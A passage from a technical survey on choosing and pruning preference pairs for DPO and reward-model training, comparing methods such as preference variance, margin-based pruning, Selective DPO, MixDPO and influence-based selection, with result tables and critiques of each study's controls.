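| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

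Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better model than training on 60,000 random pairs. Pairs chosen by these rules also gave better results than the original pairs of three other prompt collections, including Tülu 3's. The rules reduce only the number of labels needed, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

InfoMax, which selects pairs only for uncertainty, did worse than random selection for DPO but about as well for training a reward model (Melikidze and colleagues treat reward-model differences under 2 points as noise). The theory of informative labels may therefore hold for learning preferences but be a poor guide to DPO, which seems to need pairs with a clear winner. This also fits the failure in online DPO, where one model writes all the responses and few pairs differ much in quality.

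In the last row, always preferring the larger Qwen model, with no labels, did slightly better than every active rule, which weakens the case for buying labels. However, most of its advantage came from AlpacaEval. Earlier experiments showed that pairs from two fixed writers can fail badly on other models, and this set did much worse than DRTS when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related losses. A model supplied all the labels in this comparison, so the result doesn't show how much human labels would add.

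In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) make a larger claim about reinforcement learning. They report that a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on fewer than 20,000 simulated choices matched one trained on 200,000. Their method updates a reward model and the language model together as labels arrive, adds a small bonus to the training signal, and selects pairs by reward uncertainty. The main comparison combines all of these changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The versions they tried without a reward model were not competitive.

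### Preference variance

A team can also select prompts instead of pairs. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* proposes keeping the prompts whose responses differ most in reward. The starting model writes n responses to a prompt, an existing reward model scores them as r₁ to r_n, and the preference variance is

$$\mathrm{PVar}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

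Each σ(r_i − r_j) is the predicted probability that response i beats response j. The variance of these probabilities is 0 when all the scores are equal and can't exceed 0.25.

Suppose a model answers two prompts four times each. For "What is the capital of France?" the scores are 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. For a request to comfort a grieving friend, the scores are 3, 1, 0 and −1. Each set of four answers makes six pairs.

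| | Capital of France | Grieving friend |
|---|---|---|
| Score differences | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| Predicted win probabilities | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.73 to 0.98 |
| Average squared distance from ½ | 0.002 | 0.139 |

The second prompt has about 67 times the variance, so the method keeps it first. The variance depends on all the score gaps, not only the largest. If the second prompt's scores were 3, 3, 3 and −1, the largest gap would still be 4, but three of the six pairs would be ties and the variance would fall to 0.116.

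The justification is a theorem that bounds the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt x:

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(x)\rVert\;\le\;8\beta L\,\gamma(x)\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta(x)^{1/3}$$

L is the maximum response length, and γ(x) limits how strongly the model's outputs depend on its weights. The proof splits the pairs by whether their win probability is close to ½. The gradients of pairs close to ½ nearly cancel, and few pairs are far from ½ when the variance is small.

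The theorem has a gap. Its variance uses the implicit rewards of the model in training, and those are all zero before the first update. Taken literally, it implies that DPO can't take a first step on any prompt. The cause is that the proof draws both responses independently from the model and ignores which one the label marks as better. With the label included, the average gradient becomes

$$\nabla\mathcal L(x)=-\beta\,\mathbb E\left[(p^*-p_\theta)\left(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\right)\right]$$

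where p* is the true probability that people prefer y₁ and p_θ is the model's estimate. At the start p_θ is ½, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the gradient by a multiple of the square root of the variance in people's preferences. An accurate reward model can estimate that variance, so the practical idea survives. A large variance still doesn't guarantee a useful gradient, because the result is only an upper limit.

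In the main experiment, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. They trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest variance.

| Model and prompts | AlpacaEval, top / random / bottom (%) | Arena-Hard, top / random / bottom (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 34.9 / 34.8 | 32.2 / 31.0 / 30.7 |
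| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 33.6 / 32.9 | 30.0 / 28.8 / 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 31.0 / 30.1 | 19.6 / 17.7 / 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 29.1 / 28.2 | 20.4 / 18.0 / 16.7 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. The top half by variance beat the random half in all eight comparisons, by about 1.8 points on average. The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so most of the comparisons are weak evidence on their own, but their consistent direction suggests a small real effect. Selecting by variance also beat selecting by the largest score gap, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, in six tests with reward models of one, three and eight billion parameters.

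The paper reports that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave 34.3% on AlpacaEval, against 32.5% for the full set. It doesn't compare this with a random 10%, so the gain could come from training for a tenth as many updates rather than from the choice of prompts. The paper also describes the labels as human, but they came from GPT-4.

### When the reward model makes the labels pointless

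Computing preference variance requires a reward model before any labels are bought. If that model ranks responses as the annotators would, it can label the pairs itself, as it did in the main experiment. In that case, the method saves training compute but no money on labelling.

The reward model is also most confident on high-variance prompts. In the example, it predicts a 98.2% chance that the best response to the grieving-friend prompt beats the worst. If that figure is accurate, 1,000 labels on similar pairs would correct about 18 of its predictions. At $1 a label, each correction would cost about $55.

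Labels are still worth buying when the reward model is only roughly accurate for the task, for example because it was trained on casual chat and the team needs the judgment of nurses or tax lawyers. Such a model may be good enough to find prompts with varied responses but not to pick the better response. The results with a one-billion-parameter reward model are weak evidence that a rough model can select prompts, but the paper doesn't test combining that selection with better labels from people.

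### Spending a fixed label budget

1. Have two annotators label the same 300 random pairs, and score those pairs with the best available reward model or LLM judge. If it agrees with the annotators about as often as they agree with each other, let it label the training data and keep the human labels for testing.
2. If it doesn't, and one model wrote all the responses, choose prompts at random and buy one label for a random pair on each. New prompts are a better use of the money than more pairs on old ones.
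3. If the responses come from models of very different strength, use the rough reward model to pick a pair with a large predicted difference for each prompt. Spend about a fifth of the budget on random pairs anyway, since the reward model can't find the mistakes that it shares with the selection.
4. After the first 500 selected labels, count how many contradict the prediction. If fewer than 5% do, stop buying labels for such pairs and use the predictions.
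5. Compare the cost of selection with the labels it replaces. If selection adds g points at a given size and each doubling of random labels adds d points, selection is worth about 2^(g/d) times as many labels. For k labels at a price of c each, it pays only if its extra cost is below

$$\left(2^{g/d}-1\right)k\,c$$

If 10,000 labels cost $1 each, selection gains 1 point, and each doubling of the labels gains 2 points, the limit on spending for selection is about $4,100. The gain from selection, g, is hard to estimate, because even with 3,200 test prompts the difference between two win rates has a standard error of up to 1.25 points. A pilot will therefore detect an effect as large as the one in *ActiveUltraFeedback* but will probably miss one as small as the effect of preference variance. If g is zero, the whole budget should go to labels on random pairs.

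## Pruning pairs by margin and difficulty

A team with labelled pairs can use the labels to decide which to drop. The evidence conflicts on whether to drop the hard ones. Two studies from 2025 improved DPO by removing them, a third got its best results by keeping almost only hard pairs, and a 2026 study kept them but trained on them with a different loss. Wrong labels probably cause much of the conflict, because they are concentrated among the pairs that look hard.

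### Three measures of difficulty

The simplest measure is the score gap, the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. A pair with a small gap is hard because the judge rated the two responses nearly equal. If the dataset comes with ratings, this measure needs no further rating.

Validation loss measures how hard a pair is for a model. A team runs DPO on part of the dataset and computes the DPO loss on the pairs that the model hasn't seen. Averaged over three such models, it is

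$$\mathrm{VL}=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\log\sigma(m_j)$$

where m_j is the pair's implicit reward margin under model j. A high loss means that a model trained on the rest of the dataset still sides with the rejected response.

The third measure is the implicit reward margin m, which a team can compute with any DPO-trained model and the reference model it started from. For a single model, the margin and the validation loss give the same ranking of pairs, because −log σ(m) falls as m rises. The rankings differ when the margins come from different models.

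The table shows three invented pairs. For simplicity, each pair has the same margin under all three held-out models, and the last column comes from an unrelated DPO model.

| Pair | Score gap (out of 10) | Held-out margin | Validation loss | Margin from an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a correct sum preferred to a wrong one | 6 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| B: two good emails, the chosen one in bullet points | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
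| C: two essays with the label swapped by mistake | 2 | −2 | 2.13 | −3 |

From hardest to easiest, the pairs rank B, C, A by score gap; C, A, B by validation loss; and C, B, A by the unrelated model's margin. B has a low validation loss because the held-out models have learned that the dataset favors bullet points, while A has a higher loss because those models are bad at arithmetic. Ranking pairs by the absolute value of the margin, which ignores its sign, would change C from the hardest pair to the easiest.

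### Keeping the largest margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that label noise weakens what a model learns. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features and assume that the labeller adds a random error to the difference between two rewards. These errors pull the fitted weights toward zero. The paper calls this parameter shrinkage. If people prefer responses with some feature 88% of the time, the best-fitting margin is 2. If 15% of the labels are then flipped at random, the observed rate drops to 77% and the best-fitting margin to about 1.2. If half the labels are flipped, the margin is 0.

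Keeping only pairs with large margins instead increases the fitted weights, because fewer of the kept labels are flipped and pairs on which the error happened to favour the chosen response are over-represented. The weights can grow too large. If the feature predicts every remaining label, the loss keeps falling as the weights increase, and Deng and colleagues say that regularization or early stopping is then indispensable.

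Their method, BeeS, has three steps:

1. Run DPO on 2,000 random pairs with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B.
2. For every pair, compute the small model's implicit margin (without the factor β) and the score gap from a separate reward model, Skywork.
3. Convert each margin to a number between 0 and 1, combine the numbers, and keep the pairs with the highest result.

The conversion clips a margin to a range from L to U and rescales it, and the combination treats the two sources as independent:

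$$p_i=\frac{\mathrm{clip}(m_i,L,U)-L}{U-L},\qquad P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

L is −2, and U lies near the top of the observed margins. If U were 8, a pair with two margins of 5 would get p = 0.7 from each source and P = 0.84. A pair with margins of 7 and 0 would get 0.9 and 0.2, and P = 0.69. With margins of 7 and −2, P would be 0, so a margin of −2 from either source is enough to rule out a pair. A neutral margin of 0 gets 0.2 instead of 0.5, so these are not real probabilities, but the bias makes the rule stricter, which suits its purpose.

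Using both reward-model margins and implicit margins makes sense because they measure different things. The two barely correlated on the datasets that Deng and colleagues checked, while implicit margins from a 1B and a 3B model agreed closely.

The first experiment trained the 3B model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the implicit-margin ranking and measured its win rate against an old, weak OpenAI model. Pairs with the largest margins gave a win rate of 89.8%, random pairs 82.9%, pairs near zero 77.1%, and the most negative pairs 37.0%. The training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, and stayed high only on pairs near zero. So the model learns pairs with negative margins easily, but they train it in the opposite direction from the other pairs.

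Selecting pairs by a single source could also do worse than random selection. On a summarization dataset, the pairs with the largest implicit margins gave 30.8%, compared with 46.5% for random pairs and 83.3% for the combined method.

The main experiment selected 6,000 pairs, or about 10%, for Llama 3 8B. It used UltraFeedback and a variant in which Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and worst. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

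| Training data | SFT model, UltraFeedback (%) | Instruct model, UltraFeedback (%) | SFT model, Llama-written (%) | Instruct model, Llama-written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61 | 22.92 | 9.61 | 22.92 |
| Random | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
| Largest reward-model margins | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
| Both combined | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |
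| All pairs | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |

The combined rule beat random selection by 4.9 to 10.1 points, several standard errors in most columns. It beat the full dataset by only 1.4 to 4.1 points. On the original UltraFeedback, adding the second source to the implicit margin gave almost no improvement.

Every run lasted two epochs, so training on the full dataset took ten times as many updates as training on the subsets, and overtraining may explain some of the full dataset's deficit. On the summarization data, training on 2,000 random pairs also gave a better result (46.5%) than training on all 92,858 (36.8%), a difference that selection didn't cause.

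Training on selected data can also badly degrade a model. When Deng and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 and ran two epochs on 6,000 large-margin pairs, the models sometimes produced garbled text and lost more than ten points on AlpacaEval. For the Mistral model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected responses fell from −600 to −4,600. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented this.

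### Dropping pairs with high validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) claim in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some correctly labelled pairs are too hard for a given model and that training on them does harm. To check that difficulty is a stable property of a pair, they recorded the training step after which a model's margin stayed above 0.4 for each of 300 UltraFeedback test pairs. Across 40 runs (four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten random subsets), the models learned the pairs in much the same order. Ranking the pairs by validation loss gave nearly the same order (correlations of 0.92 to 0.93) and needs far fewer evaluations.

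Selective DPO splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model on each half, and uses each model to compute losses for the pairs in the other half. It does this for three random splits and averages each pair's three losses. On UltraFeedback, it then keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss and trains on them from easy to hard. Training the six scoring models takes the equivalent of three full passes over the data, so the whole procedure takes about 3.5 passes, compared with one for plain DPO.

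The main experiment tested whether the order of the pairs or the exclusion of hard ones matters. Gao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B for one epoch on all pairs in random order, on all pairs sorted from easy to hard, and on only the easiest pairs, shuffled. They used three seeds, and a reward model judged the answers. The sorted runs did well on the easy pairs and then got worse on the hard ones, falling by an average of 9.4 points on UltraFeedback. Training on only the shuffled easy pairs worked about as well as the sorted runs had before their decline, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order.

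That limits the case for curriculum ordering, or training on easy examples first. Gao and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier work on preference data. One study that sorted pairs by prompt length and attention scores found no clear benefit. Another reported gains but also used several pairs per prompt and updated the reference model during training. If a run includes the hard pairs, sorting puts them all at the end, so no later training can correct their effect.

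The experiment has no random subset of the same size for comparison. The random-order run is a partial substitute, because a checkpoint halfway through it has seen a random half of the data, though at a different point in the learning-rate schedule. The main comparison, on full AlpacaEval, doesn't include even a random-order run. Its plain DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, a DPO variant, whereas Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own method.

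An independent retest in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. It used the published validation losses to train Selective DPO on UltraFeedback and compared the result with the DPO models that SimPO's developers had released, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw one.

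| Starting model and study | Plain DPO (%) | Selective DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Gao and colleagues | 15.1 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 28.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Gao and colleagues | 18.2 / 15.5 | 24.9 / 25.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Pang and colleagues | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, Pang and colleagues | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 |

The change of judge may explain why the length-controlled scores in the last two rows are lower, but not, by itself, why Selective DPO's advantage on that measure disappeared. On Llama, the raw win rate still nearly doubled, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour long responses.

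Dropping hard pairs also lowered the models' mathematics scores. Selective DPO scored below plain DPO on GSM8K for all four models, and Mistral's score fell from 30.4 to 14.5. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to wrongly formatted answers and partly to the filter removing mathematics pairs. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6.

### Model size

If a pair can be too hard for a small model, a larger model should be able to use more of the dataset. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on sorted pairs from Argilla's DPO mix, a carefully filtered set of about 7,000 pairs. Over ten runs per model, the win rate peaked after 64% of the pairs for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B.

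In a sorted run, however, a model that has seen a larger share of the pairs has also taken more updates. A larger model could peak later because it needs more updates, regardless of how difficult the pairs are. Training each model on easy subsets of different sizes for the same number of updates would separate the two explanations.

Deng and colleagues also found that pruning helped the smaller model more. Training on a selected 10% of the data instead of the full set raised Qwen 2.5 7B's length-controlled win rate from 39.7% to 46.2%, but raised the 14B model's only from 50.0% to 50.2%. Neither study tested a model larger than 14B, so the benefit of pruning for a 70B model is unknown.

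### Keeping the smallest implicit reward gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend keeping the pairs with the lowest implicit reward margins. They compute each pair's margin with a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model and its SFT checkpoint, then train a separate model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins.

They justify this selection by the gradient weight, σ(−m). Among pairs with a margin of at least 0, the weight is largest at 0, so they argue that borderline pairs teach the most. Their argument excludes negative margins as undesirable because they indicate inverted preferences. But their method ranks pairs by signed margin, so it selects the most negative ones first. If the selecting model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, which is common with public datasets, every pair in the selected 10% has a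 negative margin, and the argument doesn't apply to any of them.

The target in their DPO experiment was the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | Selective DPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs, human labels) | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 | 16.58 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 | 17.46 |
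| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 | 16.69 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 | 18.09 |

Selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps beat random selection on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. A win rate near 18% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so none of the four differences is convincing alone, and they aren't independent because every row uses the same prompts. Training on a random 10% of the pairs gave an average win rate of 18.1%, against 18.3% for all the pairs, so dropping the other 90% made almost no difference in this set-up.

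The scale of the scores is also odd. Qi and colleagues give the SFT model a win rate of 2.6% before DPO, although two other groups measured about 12% with other judges. They also describe the score as a win rate against the model trained on the full set, but that model would score about 50% against itself, and they report 18%. They describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Gao and colleagues' method works, so the last column may not be a fair test of it.

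The preferred fraction of 10% to 15% comes from training reward models, not from DPO. On SHP, the reward model's accuracy stayed between 69.8% and 71.1% for every fraction from 10% to 100%, so no fraction was clearly best. Computing the gaps also takes up most of the time saved by training on fewer pairs. On the Skywork data, selection plus training took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on everything.

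### Training on hard pairs with a different loss

Pang and colleagues agree that DPO handles small-gap pairs badly. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each, and the win rate fell as the gap shrank. DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings lowered the model's length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%.

Their explanation is that two similar responses give unstable gradients, which can lower the probability of both. Supervised training on the chosen response avoids this, because it only raises that response's probability. Their method, MixDPO, therefore chooses the loss by the score gap:

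$$\mathcal L=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(m) & \text{if } s_c-s_r\ge\tau\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x,\,y_{c,<t}) & \text{if } s_c-s_r<\tau\end{cases}$$

Here s_c and s_r are the two ratings, T is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and τ is 0.5. On UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs fall below the threshold. Training starts with DPO on the other pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest, and ends with supervised training on those 7,387 pairs.

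Of the three invented pairs, only the two emails would get the supervised loss. The pair with the swapped label has a score gap of 2, so the method would still train on it with DPO. The same judge produces both the scores and the label, so a small gap can show that the judge was unsure, but not that it was confidently wrong.

On UltraFeedback, the method raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from plain DPO's 9.4% to 14.4%, and Mistral 7B's from 5.1% to 7.7%. On Llama, though, both Arena-Hard win rates fell, one from 20.4% to 16.6% and the other from 31.2% to 26.3%. In an ablation, supervised training on the hard pairs clearly raised the length-controlled win rate compared with discarding them, but slightly lowered the raw one.

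The variations on the method are less encouraging. With Llama on UltraFeedback, plain DPO's length-controlled win rate was 9.4%.

| Version of MixDPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap, τ = 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| Score gap, τ = 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| Score gap, τ = 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Difficulty from a reward model's margin | 7.1 | 28.0 |
| Difficulty from the distance between embeddings | 8.8 | 19.1 |
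| τ = 0.5, with the hardest tenth and the next hardest tenth swapped | 8.7 | 30.3 |

Only one of the six versions beat plain DPO on the length-controlled measure. Pang and colleagues present the last row as evidence of robustness to noisy ratings, but swapping just two neighbouring tenths of the ranking removed the entire gain. Either the result is extremely sensitive to which pairs are used in the supervised stage, or the score varies a lot between training runs. Without repeated runs, there is no way to tell which.

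The supervised stage may also help for a reason unrelated to the information in hard pairs. Pang and colleagues note that it counteracts the growth in answer length that DPO causes, which would raise the length-controlled score. Supervised training on randomly selected pairs might do the same, but they didn't test this. Supervised training on all the chosen responses, without DPO, gave win rates below 3% on both models, so the responses are not especially good examples.

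### Wrong labels among the hard pairs

A pair can look hard because its responses are nearly equal in quality, because the model lacks a skill, or because its label is wrong. A label error flips the sign of the margin, so wrong labels concentrate among the pairs with the lowest margins or highest validation losses. How many of these pairs are mislabeled depends on the dataset.

As a rough model, assume that margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 1 for correctly labelled pairs and −1 for mislabelled ones. If 15% of all labels are wrong, 78% of the pairs in the lowest tenth by margin are mislabelled. If 3% are wrong, only 22% of the lowest tenth are. Dropping the lowest tenth therefore removes mostly mistakes from the noisier dataset and mostly valid, difficult pairs from the cleaner one.

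All four studies used UltraFeedback, which has well-documented scoring errors and ties. Argilla's mix is cleaner. Gao and colleagues found that the hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback than on Argilla's mix, as we would expect if label noise were the cause. When Pang and colleagues tested Selective DPO on Argilla's mix, it scored only 0.7 points higher than plain DPO on the length-controlled measure and 7 points lower on the raw one. But one dataset is about nine times as large as the other, so label quality isn't the only possible cause of these differences.

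Gao and colleagues reject label noise as the main explanation. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla's pairs, and performance didn't recover. This test can detect label errors only if most of the labels are wrong. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping them all would make three quarters wrong. They also ran the test on the cleaner dataset, where errors should be rarest.

Their better evidence comes from UltraFeedback, where they flipped only the labels that a reward model rejected. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama, much less than Selective DPO did, so wrong labels that a reward model can detect don't account for the whole effect. However, they judged two of the three Argilla pairs with the highest loss to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks only for punctuation, but the chosen response adds a long description of the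 Alaskan coast. The pairs they printed from near the 60% mark had correct labels and needed arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino.

Qi and colleagues' result doesn't fit this account. Keeping the pairs with the smallest signed margins should fill a subset with errors, and when Deng and colleagues did that, the win rate collapsed. One difference is that Deng and colleagues' small model had learned from the same dataset, so a negative margin meant a conflict with the other labels. Qi and colleagues' selector had learned its preferences elsewhere, so a negative margin could mean only that those preferences differed from the dataset's. Qi and colleagues' result is the weakest of the four because the gains are small, the baseline is strange and the method doesn't match the theory. A team should test this way of pruning before relying on it.

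### How well the studies controlled the comparison

| Study | Random subset of the same size | Equal updates | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Yes, in the main experiments | With the random subset, not with the full data | No |
| Gao and colleagues | No | No | Three seeds for ordering, ten runs for model size |
| Qi and colleagues | Yes | With the random subset, not with the full data | One score per setting |
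| Pang and colleagues | No | Yes, one epoch on all pairs | No, only the benchmark's own standard errors |

None of the studies passes all three checks. The best-supported finding comes from Deng and colleagues' comparison with random subsets, where the gains are too large for evaluation noise to explain. It shows that large-margin pairs are a better choice than random ones for a team that can train on only 10% of its data, but not that a team able to use all its data should discard the other 90%.

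Before running these methods in full, a team with UltraFeedback-like data can train a small model on a few thousand random pairs, compute margins for the rest, and read 100 pairs from the lowest tenth. It can then remove that tenth if most of the labels it read are wrong, or keep it if most are right, especially in mathematics, where the pairs that look hardest may be the most useful for training. Some methods that select pairs by estimated influence instead keep the middle of the ranking and drop both extremes.

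As with a cleaned set, the team should compare a pruned set with the full data and with a random subset of the same size. They should also measure GSM8K accuracy and average answer length, because AlpacaEval alone would not have shown the collapse in Mistral's arithmetic.

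## Pruning pairs by their estimated influence on the model

Influence methods estimate whether training on a pair would improve the model's answers to other prompts, by estimating how much it would lower the model's loss on a separate validation set. A pair's margin shows only whether the model agrees with the label. In a 2025 study, selecting pairs by estimated influence beat random selection by 7 to 11.5 points of win rate on two 8B models. The selection rule dropped the pairs with the highest scores as well as those with the lowest.

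### From retraining to a gradient product

The exact version is a leave-one-out comparison. A team trains on all N pairs to get weights θ, then removes one pair d and retrains to get θ₋d. The influence of d is the change in the average validation loss:

$$I(d)=L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_{-d})-L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)$$

A positive value means the model got worse without the pair, so the pair was helping. Scoring 60,000 pairs this way takes 60,001 training runs.

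Influence functions avoid the retraining. If θ is a minimum of the training loss, removing one pair shifts that minimum by about (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ; d), where ℓ is the loss on the pair. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around θ. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the validation loss gives

$$I(d)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta;d)$$

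Both steps are first-order approximations, which keep only the linear effect of a small change. This approximation is reasonable for a single pair among thousands. The assumption that θ is a minimum is harder to justify, because DPO runs usually stop after one to three epochs, while the training loss is still falling.

For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries. The usual shortcut replaces it with the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. Dropping the constant 1/N leaves an inner product of two gradients:

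$$I(d)\approx\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(\theta;d)$$

Multiplied by the learning rate, this score is how much one small gradient step on d would lower the validation loss. It measures the effect of the next step from the current weights, not the effect of leaving the pair out of a full training run, so a pair's score can change during training.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) tested influence estimates for training reward models. It found that the shortcut, plain gradient similarity, was better than influence estimates at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones, which matter most for pruning. The test used only one small dataset because of the computation required.

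### What influence measures in DPO

The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is −βσ(−m)(g_c − g_r), where m is the margin and g_c and g_r are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. With n validation pairs, the inner product becomes

$$I(d)\approx\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\left\langle\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-m_i)\left(g_c^{(i)}-g_r^{(i)}\right),\;g_c-g_r\right\rangle$$

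Averaging over the validation pairs gives the direction in which they would push the model. A training pair scores high if it pushes the model in the same direction and the model has not yet learned it.

Take a model with two weights and a validation direction of (0.4, 0.2). The table leaves out the factor β².

| Pair | g_c − g_r | Margin | Gradient weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, not yet learned | (3, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
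| Correct label, already learned | (3, 1) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| The learned pair with its label swapped | (−3, −1) | −3 | 0.95 | −1.33 |

Mislabeled pairs therefore tend to rank at the bottom, and pairs the model has already learned score near zero, whatever their quality.

The formula weights the validation pairs in the same way, so it is sensitive to wrong labels among them. Suppose 10% of the validation labels are wrong, and the correct pairs have a margin of 0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. The correct pairs contribute 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.34 to the direction and the wrong ones subtract 0.06. If the margins grow to 3 and −3, the correct pairs contribute 0.04 and the wrong ones subtract 0.10, so the direction reverses. A team should therefore compute influence early, before the model has fitted most of the data.

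*PRISM* (2026), a method for selecting fine-tuning examples, also averages its target examples unequally, weighting each by the model's preference for the desired response.

### Why the middle third worked best

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether high-influence pairs are the best ones to train on. They randomly drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, then ran five epochs of DPO on SFT versions of Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B. After each epoch, they computed the influence of every training pair, sorted the pairs by influence into three equal groups, and continued training from that checkpoint on each group separately.

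| Group | Training loss | Loss on the test pairs | Average margin on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | Fell | Rose | Fell below zero |
| Middle third | Fell | Fell steadily | Rose |
| Highest third | Fell | Fell, then rose | Rose |

The third of pairs with the lowest estimated influence behaved as the theory predicts. The model could fit these pairs, but fitting them moved it away from the preferences in the rest of the data.

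The result for the highest third is stranger, because loss and margin normally move in opposite directions. They can rise together if a few pairs gain very large margins while the margins of most others fall. If two of ten test pairs have a margin of 10 and the other eight have −0.5, the average margin is 1.6, but the average loss is 0.78, worse than the 0.69 of an untrained model. Zhang and colleagues interpret the joint rise as overfitting to a narrow part of the data. To prevent it, their truncated influence function keeps only the pairs whose influence lies between a lower and an upper threshold.

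They attribute the result to noise in the validation set. Annotators disagree about what a good answer is, so the pairs that best match the validation gradient may be matching its errors. Their proof shows that noisier validation labels weaken the correlation between estimated and true influence. But the correlation stays positive, so pairs in the highest third should still be better on average than those in the middle third, though by a smaller margin.

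Another possible explanation is that influence is a first-order approximation, so it predicts the effect of the next small training step. The pairs in the highest third by influence all push the model in roughly the same direction, and repeated passes over them can carry it far beyond the range where the prediction holds. The test loss fell before it rose, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the high-influence pairs are good and do harm only when a model trains on little else.

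The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it didn't include a randomly chosen third of the pairs for comparison. The same pattern appeared when the groups overlapped and each held 60% of the pairs.

### LossDiff-IRM

Computing exact influence takes a separate gradient for every training pair. Zhang and colleagues replace exact influence with two scores that need only forward passes, which compute the model's probabilities but no gradients.

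One score, LossDiff, uses an auxiliary model, a copy of the current model with further training on the validation set:

$$\mathrm{LossDiff}(d)=\ell(\theta;d)-\ell(\theta_{\mathrm{val}};d)$$

A high LossDiff means that learning from the validation set also made the model better at this pair. If the auxiliary model were one gradient step away from the current one, LossDiff would equal the influence times the learning rate, to first order. In practice, an epoch on the validation set takes hundreds of steps, so this approximation is less accurate.

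The other score is the implicit reward margin (IRM), which doesn't use the validation set at all. The selection then works as follows:

1. Train the SFT model with DPO for one epoch on the training pairs.
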